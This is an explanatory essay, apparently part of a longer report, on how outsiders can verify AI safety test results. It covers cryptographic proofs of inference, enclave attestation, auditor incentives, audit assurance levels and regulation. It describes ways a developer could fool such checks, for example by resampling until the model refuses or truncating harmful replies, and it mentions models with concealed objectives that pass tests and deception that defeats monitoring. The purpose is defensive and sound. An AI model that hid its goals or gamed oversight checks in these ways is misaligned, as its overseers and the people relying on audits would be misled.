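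This limitation is hard to avoid. Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved in 1994 that a zero-knowledge proof needs both interaction and some chance of error. Ilango quotes other researchers' intuitive explanation that someone who receives a convincing proof in a single message can forward it, and so has gained the ability to prove the claim to others. That ability is what third parties want. Ilango shows that, under some unproved but well-studied assumptions, a single-message proof that never supports a false claim can still provide a slightly weaker kind of secrecy.

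### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Ana's proof needs a secret coin toss, but in many interactive proofs the verifier can ask her questions openly, provided the prover has committed himself first. Suppose a map has 100 borders, and Paul claims he can colour it with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round, he shuffles his three colours and publishes a commitment to each country's colour. The verifier picks a border at random, and Paul reveals the colours on either side. The shuffling stops her from piecing together his solution.

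If Paul has no solution, at least two neighbouring countries have the same colour, so he has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being caught in each round. His chance of getting through 1,400 rounds is at most 0.99^1,400, which is below one in a million. But a forger who knows which border the verifier will pick only has to give the two countries on that border different colours.

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way to do without the verifier:

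1. Paul prepares the commitments for all the rounds at once.
2. He calculates a fingerprint of the whole set with a hash function such as SHA-256, and a public rule turns it into a list of borders, one for each round.
3. He reveals the colours at those borders and publishes everything.

A reader recalculates the fingerprint and checks the colours. Paul can't tailor his commitments to the borders on the list, because changing any commitment changes the list of borders. The proof therefore convinces people who never dealt with him, and they can check it years later.

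Paul can, however, try again in private. If the soundness error is one in a million, he needs to try about a million sets of commitments to cheat successfully, which a computer can do quickly. This kind of proof therefore needs a far smaller soundness error than one in which a person asks the questions. With 10,000 rounds, Paul's chance of success per attempt would be about 1 in 10^43.

The method also largely answers Easwaran's objection to probabilistic proofs that a number n is prime. Suppose an author derives fifty candidates from the fingerprints of n joined to 1, 2, 3 and so on. A reader can recalculate them, so she doesn't have to trust the author's account of how they were chosen. The author could still search for a composite number that passes with its own candidates, but each passes with probability below 1 in 10^30. If he tried a billion numbers a second for a century, his chance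 of success would be less than 1 in 100 billion. The proof therefore contains everything the reader needs, provided the hash function that produces the fingerprints has no pattern the author can exploit.

Proofs of computation can rely on a hash for their random draw because their soundness error is often below 1 in 2^100. The developer's test of 1,000 requests has a soundness error of about 1 in 23,000, so a developer who kept making trivial changes to the system prompt would soon get a favourable draw from a hash. The test's draw therefore still has to come from an outside source, such as a beacon.

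### What the hash function has to do

Cryptographers prove that the Fiat-Shamir method is secure by treating the hash function as a "random oracle", whose outputs are completely random. No real hash function fits that description, since each is a fixed program that anyone can run and study. For years, the only protocols known to fail because of this difference were contrived.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes a failure in a standard protocol for proving that a program produced a stated output. Roughly, someone who can choose how the program is written can prepare a version for which the protocol will accept their proof of a false output.

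Experts disagree about how serious this is. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, calls the paper exciting in theory but predicts no practical attacks, because the attack still works only in highly contrived situations. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the cryptographer Eylon Yogev thinks someone could use the attack to steal money. His colleague Ran Canetti wonders whether cryptographers should revisit other results they think they have proved.

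The attack works only if the attacker prepares the program. In a safety test, a developer that writes both the model's software and the proof could do this, so outsiders should want the proof to cover a standard, published program that the developer did not design for the test. They could also ask for challenges from a beacon, but many of these protocols need a fresh challenge after every message. With one beacon value every three seconds, a protocol of 1,000 rounds would take at least 50 minutes.

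### Proofs of what a language model answered

In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed using such proofs for evaluations, so that a developer can keep its model's weights private while proving that they achieve a stated accuracy or fairness score on public test data. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, calls this work foundational. It also finds that none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs, and it considers the proofs far too slow for the most advanced models.

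Until recently, producing a proof took minutes even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proofs for versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an established system, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's performance on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models of around 30 billion parameters.

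| Reported by | Model | Amount of text | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | One complete run | 388 seconds |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) |
| Pogorelec | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one GPU, at 110 tokens a second |

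The last two figures aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. Sable checks the whole reply. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the model's most probable next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard.

Two of the differences that Solberg lists matter a great deal for safety tests. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that a model makes when it picks its words, so a developer can rerun the model until it gives a genuine refusal. If the model refuses a request nine times in ten, this takes 1.1 attempts on average. Sable prevents this selection by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies. FlashProve also accepts a shortened reply as complete, so someone could cut off a harmful answer after a harmless first sentence. Sable's proof covers the rule that decides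 when the model stops.

FlashProve protects secrecy better than Sable because its proofs reveal nothing about a model's weights. Each Sable proof reveals a little, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends the current version of Sable for auditors of open-weight models.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If the developer's 1,000 test conversations were all that long, proving them would cost about $64 and take one GPU 26 hours. An auditor could check the proofs on a single processor core in a little over five hours, but would have to store about 140 gigabytes. This is affordable for a test, but proving every answer of a service with ten million such requests a day would cost $640,000 a day.

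### The model in the proof and the model in use

A proof covers arithmetic with whole numbers, but companies normally run their models with rounded decimals. Results with rounded decimals can depend on the hardware and on how it groups the work. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the original model with a whole-number version. On a standard set of Wikipedia texts, the most probable next token in Solberg's version differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

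Average ability changes less. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg's version stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But even that difference would be too large for the developer's claim, which limits failures to 1%. A developer that proves results for the whole-number version should also serve that version or test the original separately.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the replacement. The provider runs its model as usual, commits to a record of the intermediate results, and proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct to within normal rounding. If a hash function chooses the blocks, Song's system makes 315 random checks, a number that accounts for a provider making 2^64 attempts to cheat. If the seed for the random choice comes from outside, the system makes 153 checks and aims for a less strict error bound.

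Random checks catch only widespread cheating, for the same reason that random requests catch only common failures. By default, Song's guarantee allows a provider to replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. This may be good enough for customers who worry that a provider will save money by running a cheaper model, but a developer could turn a harmful answer into a refusal by replacing far fewer tokens. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the work, and would still let the developer replace the first sentence of a long reply.

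Software errors are another concern. FlashProve's team proved in Lean that the protocol rejects false statements, apart from a tiny chance of error. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so people still have to compare them by hand. Solberg calculates an error probability of about 1 in 2^103 for Sable, assuming an ideal hash function. A serious bug in the program that checks the proofs is far more likely than that, so the chance of such a bug limits how reliable the verification can be.

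### Letting a chip vouch for the test

The alternative is to run the test on hardware that can sign a statement about what it did. Many modern processors can create an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the program in the enclave. The signed statement is called an attestation, and anyone can check it with the manufacturer's public key.

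Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to show the other its secrets:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. An enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement that the key belongs to an enclave running that software.
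3. The developer checks the statement and sends its model encrypted with the key. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions to that score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The developer can't secretly rerun the test until it gets a good score, because every new enclave has a new key and the auditor would have to upload the questions again. The auditor's program could also take a beacon value as input and use it to draw requests from a committed pool. The signed statement would then cover the draw too, and anyone could compare the beacon value recorded in it with the published one.

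Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using an enclave from Amazon Web Services (AWS). They had to compress the model to fit it into memory. For each of three tests, they ran 500 prompts in the enclave and on an ordinary GPU with the uncompressed model:

| Measure | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
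| Toxic outputs on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as ordinary GPU use. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, but that is for the same kind of processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, a test of a million tokens would take one machine more than six days. Most of the overhead comes from running the model without a GPU. The researchers expect a version for GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost as little as five times the ordinary price.

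Cryptographic proofs are no longer orders of magnitude slower than the enclave prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues, who also dismissed proofs for being that much slower than enclaves. Solberg's price comes to about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens for a model four times as large, although the two teams used different hardware and counted costs differently. If GPU enclaves reach the expected fivefold overhead, they will again be much cheaper than proofs.

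### Checking that the tested model is the one answering

The protocol has a further stage for people who use the model after the audit. The service runs in another enclave, which fetches the audit's signed statement from the public log before it loads the model. If the model's fingerprint differs from the one in the statement, the enclave stops. Otherwise, a member of the hospital's staff can send an encrypted question and receive the answer with a new attestation, which links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. Her software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the log.

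If the developer replaces version 2.1 with version 2.2, the check fails, whether the developer was dishonest or just installed the wrong file. An outsider can also keep the attestation and later use it to show a regulator that the audited model gave a dangerous answer. A cryptographic proof can serve the same purpose if the developer uses the same published commitment for both the test and the service.

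For this to work, the fingerprint must cover everything that affects the answer. Song lists changes that don't alter the weights, such as a different hidden prompt, a lower reasoning effort or a shortened conversation. The developer's claim was about version 2.1 "with its current system prompt and filters", so an attestation that covered only the weights would leave out the system prompt and the filters.

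Auditing a compressed model leaves a subtler gap. Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to deploy the full model after an audit of the compressed one if an enclave made the compressed version and signed a statement linking the two. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the full model. In their own test, the two models' scores for correct answers differed by 7.5 percentage points, so a hospital that uses the full model should want that model tested.

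### Where the trust goes

An attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in whoever makes and runs the secure hardware, which in this prototype is AWS. Song objects that users then depend on the vendor's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attack. The objection has some force, since Schnabl and colleagues themselves cite several published attacks on other vendors' enclaves. Their design includes the software version in the signed statement, so users can reject versions with known weaknesses.

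Outsiders who rely on an attestation therefore still have to trust the vendor, but only about what a machine ran. AWS can vouch for that without knowing anything about weapons or medicine. It also has many customers who rely on its enclaves for other purposes and would leave if it forged signatures. There is less reason to trust a vendor that sells AI models when the test is of one of its own.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makes of hardware so that each outsider can choose which to trust. An outsider who requires matching results from two independent makes is much less likely to be misled than one who relies on either alone. But the developer then has to load its weights onto both, which raises the risk of a leak. If each make has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is about 2%.

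| | Cryptographic proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | A committed model, in a whole-number version, gives this output for this input | A machine ran this program on this model and these questions, with this result |
| What outsiders must assume | The hash function has no exploitable pattern, and the checking software has no serious bug | The vendor is honest, and nobody has broken its chips, firmware or keys |
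| Cost compared with ordinary use | 41 to 50 times for Sable, 72 to 94 times for FlashProve | About 48 times for the prototype, perhaps 5 times with suitable GPUs |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the commitment and the proof, in under 20 seconds per proof for the 400-billion and 32-billion-parameter models above | Anyone with the vendor's public key, almost at once |
| Who can learn the weights | Nobody with FlashProve; with Sable, someone who collects enough proofs | Someone who breaks into the enclave |

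### What a valid proof adds to a clean test

Either method can show that a stated test ran on a stated model, but not that the test was good. How much a proof raises a reader's confidence therefore depends on why she doubted the result. Suppose she thinks a false claim has a 10% chance of passing for reasons unrelated to the random trials, with 6 points for the developer inventing answers or testing a different model, and 4 points for requests that don't resemble real use or graders who miss failures. Without a proof, 1,000 clean responses can multiply her odds that the claim is true by at most about 10. A proof that rules out invented answers and a different model raises that limit to about 25. If she had assigned 4 points to those reasons and 6 to the others, the limit would rise only to about 17.

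If a program grades the answers, a proof can cover the grading too. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave scores the answers and signs the result, but the signature also covers any mistakes the grader makes. Outsiders who see only an overall score can't find those mistakes. If the answers are safe to show, the auditor could commit to each one and use a beacon value to select some for outsiders to inspect, as in NoCherry.

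The developer's claim about weapons requests depends on the judgement of two specialists who read each response, and that judgement cannot be run inside a circuit or enclave. A valid proof lets outsiders be confident that the committed model gave those 1,000 responses to those 1,000 requests, but they must still take the specialists' word that all of the responses were refusals.

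## Judging an auditor's report that outsiders cannot check

The two specialists who scored the developer's 1,000 responses can tell usable help with weapons from a refusal, but most people who read their scores cannot. A reader without that skill or access to the model must rely on an auditor's word that the test was sound.

### Knowing something through someone else

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a reader has good reason to accept a claim if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she could not understand the expert's evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of the work. Hardwig concluded that either each author knows the result without having most of the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

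*The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) describes the reader as depending on an expert to be truthful, competent and careful, and to recognise the limits of her own knowledge. An auditor who lacks only this last quality might sincerely report that a model has no concealed objective, even though her tests could show only that it behaved well while she watched.

When a developer chooses and pays its own safety auditor, the reader of the audit report needs evidence that the auditor is reliable. This follows from either side of a long philosophical disagreement about testimony. David Hume thought a listener needs evidence that a speaker is reliable, while Thomas Reid thought she may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason for doubt. The developer's choice and payment of the auditor give the reader such a reason, so she needs the evidence even on Reid's view.

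### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a layperson who has to choose between rival experts but cannot judge their reasoning. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she can use, and each suggests a question about an AI auditor.

| Evidence | Question about the auditor | Why the answer may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in argument | When people criticised its earlier reports, did it answer their points? | A good debater may be wrong |
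| Agreement of other experts | Did anyone reach the same conclusion using their own tests? | They may share its mistakes |
| Credentials | Who has checked its competence to judge this kind of claim? | The body that issued the certificate may have low standards |
| Interests | Who chose it, who paid it, and who could stop it from publishing? | An auditor with no stake in the result may still be incompetent |
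| Track record | Which of its past conclusions have later events confirmed or refuted? | Rare failures may take years to appear |

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the layperson's best evidence. Someone who cannot judge an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

Outcomes rarely test the judgment of an auditor who clears models of catastrophic risk. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and an unsafe model has a 10% chance of failing visibly in its first year. A careless auditor who clears every model would still have an 82% chance of seeing no visible failures among ten models that year. A perfect auditor would never see one, so a clean record is only 1.2 times as likely for a perfect auditor as for a careless one. Auditors could build a more informative record by also forecasting common failures, such as how often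 users will get past a filter in the next three months.

When an auditor's interests bias its reports, a report that goes against the bias is usually stronger evidence than one that fits it. Suppose an auditor friendly to developers clears 99% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. Its approval roughly doubles the odds that a model is safe, but its disapproval raises the odds that the model is unsafe 50-fold. An auditor inclined to see danger might clear 60% of safe models and 2% of unsafe ones. Its approval raises the odds that a model is safe 30-fold, while its disapproval raises the odds that the model is unsafe about 2.5-fold.

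Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. If these ties bias the evaluators towards finding danger, readers should discount their warnings somewhat but give more weight to their reports that find no danger.

Financial ties usually create the opposite bias. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, covered by credits that OpenAI paid for. Credits are less tempting than a fee, but whoever supplies them can limit how much testing the evaluator does.

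Evaluators may also depend on developers for access. In the discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. Losing them would do much more harm to an auditor whose business is testing unreleased models.

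### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the results of testing a different system with the state's pollution regulator.

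They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers changed the rules for two years:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors according to their accuracy.

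Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Outsiders can look for this pattern without measuring anything themselves.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

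The repeat measurements would be the easiest part for AI regulators to copy. Suppose an auditor has misreported ten of the 1,000 responses. If a second team rescored a random fifth of the responses, it would have about an 89% chance of examining at least one of those ten. The second team would have to be independent of the auditor and have the same access to the responses. Developers could also pay into a common pool, for example through a levy.

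Random assignment would be harder because it needs many qualified auditors. If only three firms can audit the most advanced models, each can expect to audit the same developer again soon and may want to stay on good terms with it. The researchers also introduced their changes together, so copying only one might achieve much less.

A more important difference is that Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure chimney emissions, and the new rules gave them a reason to report the results honestly. An honest AI auditor may still be unable to tell whether a model has a concealed objective, and changing how the auditor is paid will not solve that.

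### Why a second audit may add little

When one auditor's word is weak evidence, a second auditor's can help, but how much depends on whether both could make the same mistake. Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

Suppose each of two auditors clears every safe model and wrongly clears 10% of unsafe ones. One favourable report multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 10. Let c be the probability of a shared mistake that makes both auditors clear an unsafe model, perhaps because they use the same pool of requests or because the developer has hidden the same problem from both. Let u be the probability that an auditor clears an unsafe model through a mistake of its own when there is no shared mistake. Both auditors then clear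 an unsafe model with probability

c + (1 − c)u²

The table keeps each auditor's total error at 10% and changes only how much of it they share.

| Probability of a shared mistake | Chance that both clear an unsafe model | Likelihood ratio after two favourable reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 |
| 2% | 2.7% | 38 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 19 |
| 8% | 8.0% | 12.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 |

When the probability of a shared mistake is 8%, the second report raises the likelihood ratio only from 10 to 12.4. A hundred more auditors with the same weakness could not raise it above 12.5.

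A less accurate auditor who uses different methods can be more useful. If she wrongly clears 30% of unsafe models but her mistakes are independent of the first auditor's, the two favourable reports together multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 33. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, also lists the use of a different method as one benefit of outside assessment.

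Auditors paid by the same developer create a further problem if the developer decides which reports to publish. Suppose it hires three independent auditors, each with a 10% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model, and publishes a single favourable report. At least one auditor will clear an unsafe model 27% of the time, so the published report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 3.7. A reader therefore needs to know how many auditors the developer hired, as well as what the published report concluded.

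### How deeply auditors look

A reader also needs to know how much an auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and most assessments covered a model at one moment rather than the company's practices over time.

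They propose four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can examine | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model's answers and visible reasoning, some internal documents, and key staff | Deliberate concealment, and practices that differ from the documents |
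| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their training data, with continuous monitoring | Deception that defeats the monitoring, and chips that someone has tampered with |
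| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An audit's level describes the strength of its evidence, so a level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to become practical during 2026, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, and those organisations would benefit from more auditing.

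They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR's later work on Claude Mythos 5.1, which lasted only ten business days, also looks closest to level 1. At that level, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so a favourable report cannot reassure someone who suspects the company of lying.

An accurate audit of one system can also be misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models, including internal ones and versions customised for particular clients. If the hospital buys a customised version, an audit of the standard product may not apply to it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

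Level 4, or "treaty-grade", is meant for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. It requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies, for the reason the calculation above illustrates.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with such an agreement. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices that monitor the data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. If a state tampered with its chips, an engineer might still report it. The human methods could start soonest, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Much of the hardware does not yet exist or needs far more testing.

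### What laws and pledges require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

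California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish safety plans and promptly report serious incidents, but it does not require an outside audit.

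In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, and public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its outside assessment system. The state's legislature has passed SB 813, under which California would certify independent verifiers by 2028.

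An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises only if the promises are definite. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider", which a company can satisfy no matter what it does. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

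Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks from around the world. For each, they asked what access someone would need to verify the safety claims involved, and whether independent evaluators routinely had that access in 2024 and 2025. They call any shortfall the "audit gap". Of the seven cases they examine most closely, none was free of it:

- They rated the EU's Article 55 amber, meaning that evaluators could close the gap with better arrangements for access.
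- They rated SB 53 red, because its claims about catastrophic risk presuppose access that evaluators do not yet have at scale.
- Singapore's AI Verify came out best, with a rating between green and amber, since many of its claims concern behaviour that outsiders can test.

These ratings involve considerable judgement. Seth and Sankarapu list behavioural tests and documents as the accepted evidence for both SB 53 and Article 55, so the different ratings depend on how they read the claims in each law. A company may satisfy SB 53 with documents that nobody can verify independently, so a red rating does not mean that companies are breaking the law. Seth and Sankarapu also note that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required third parties to determine whether a developer met its safety duties. SB 53 dropped that requirement.

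Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the underlying White House accord does not define who may be an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but readers can check her objection against the published accord.

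Without such standards, readers learn very little from an announcement that a company has hired an auditor, since the Gujarat plants all had external auditors too.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict what auditors see. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Privacy and export laws also limit what a company may share, and an auditor who works for several rivals could pass information between them.

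Other industries manage similar risks by letting outsiders see sensitive material only under controlled conditions. In mergers, "clean teams" study a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on company premises, use monitored computers, and face penalties for leaks. The European policy organisation interface argues that the EU code can keep commercial details protected while outsiders carry out robust evaluations.

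Attestations from secure hardware can replace trust in the auditor, but only on the question of what ran. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the tests, but Brundage and colleagues report that these trials covered only small models not in commercial use.

These methods weaken the case for refusing all access, but they do not remove every risk. A reader should therefore ask whether the company refused any of the auditor's requests, and why. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Readers can do the same only if the report lists the refusals.

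A company might also object that deep audits take too long, since it may replace a model within months. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, about once a year, and automated monitoring could cover things that change daily. This would leave less to check before each release.

### Tests whose method is secret

Government testers may have better access than private auditors, but the public still has to decide how much the testers' approval means. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but it has not published the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

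The government found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). These include a seven-page text of the framework, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified material, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal discussions. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports the nonprofit's complaint that the public does not know which companies take part or what legal authority the framework has.

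Suppose a reader gives 25% credence to the possibility that the secret test is rigorous and passes only 5% of unsafe models. She gives the other 75% to a lenient test that passes 80% of them. Safe models pass either way. From her point of view, an unsafe model passes with probability

0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.61

A pass therefore multiplies her odds that the model is safe by only about 1.6, even if the test is excellent. The same pass would multiply them by 20 if the government published enough to convince her that the test was rigorous.

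She may not even know whether the government tested a particular model. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear which models the framework covers. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that a released model went through the test, its release multiplies her odds by about 1.2.

Keeping the test requests secret is reasonable, but the government could publish the number of requests, the pass mark, the rules for choosing evaluators and what happens after a failure without revealing any request. Colorado publishes the rules and risk limits for its election audits in advance, and this does not help anyone cheat because nobody knows which ballots the dice will select.

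The government could also let independent inspectors with security clearance examine the classified parts and report on whether the testers followed the published rules. The public would then rely on the inspectors' word, but it could ask Goldman's questions about them. The public can already ask those questions about the officials who run the tests, but it cannot find out what the officials mean by a pass.

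## What an auditor, a regulator and a member of the public may each conclude

People who know the rules of a test and hear the same result can still be entitled to different degrees of confidence. Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that answers patients' questions about their medicines. An auditor draws 30,000 questions at random from a large pool of real ones, and pharmacists judge that none of the model's answers is dangerous. The auditor, a regulator and a patient all want to know whether the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions or once in a million. If the service handles a million questions a day, the first rate means 100 dangerous answers a day and the second means one.

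All three start at even odds but disagree about the error floor q, the chance that the run would have passed whatever the model was like. The auditor drew the questions herself and puts q at 1%. The regulator has read the auditor's records and puts it at 5%. The patient has read only a press release and puts it at 20%.

In a sound run, the probability of getting through all 30,000 questions is 0.9999^30,000, or 4.98%, for the worse model and 0.999999^30,000, or 97.0%, for the better one. With the 1% error floor included, the auditor's probability of a pass is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0498 = 0.059 for the worse model and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.970 = 0.971 for the better one. A pass is therefore 16.4 times as likely with the better model, so it moves her odds from 1:1 to 16.4:1, and she should be 94% confident that the model has the lower failure rate.

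| | Auditor | Regulator | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing regardless (q) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the worse model passes | 5.9% | 9.7% | 24.0% |
| Chance that the better model passes | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 16.4 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| Credence in the lower rate | 94% | 91% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio after 300,000 clean questions | 74 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Credence after 300,000 clean questions | 99% | 94% | 80% |

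The larger test slightly lowers the patient's credence, from 80.3% to 79.9%. Even the better model has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 questions, so a perfect record makes her a little more suspicious of the test. Her credence peaks at about 82.5%, after around 60,000 questions without a failure.

### Which numbers are invented

Nobody has measured the three values of q. The patient's 20% may not be unusually high, since *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But this attitude towards companies can't be converted into a probability that a particular test was rigged.

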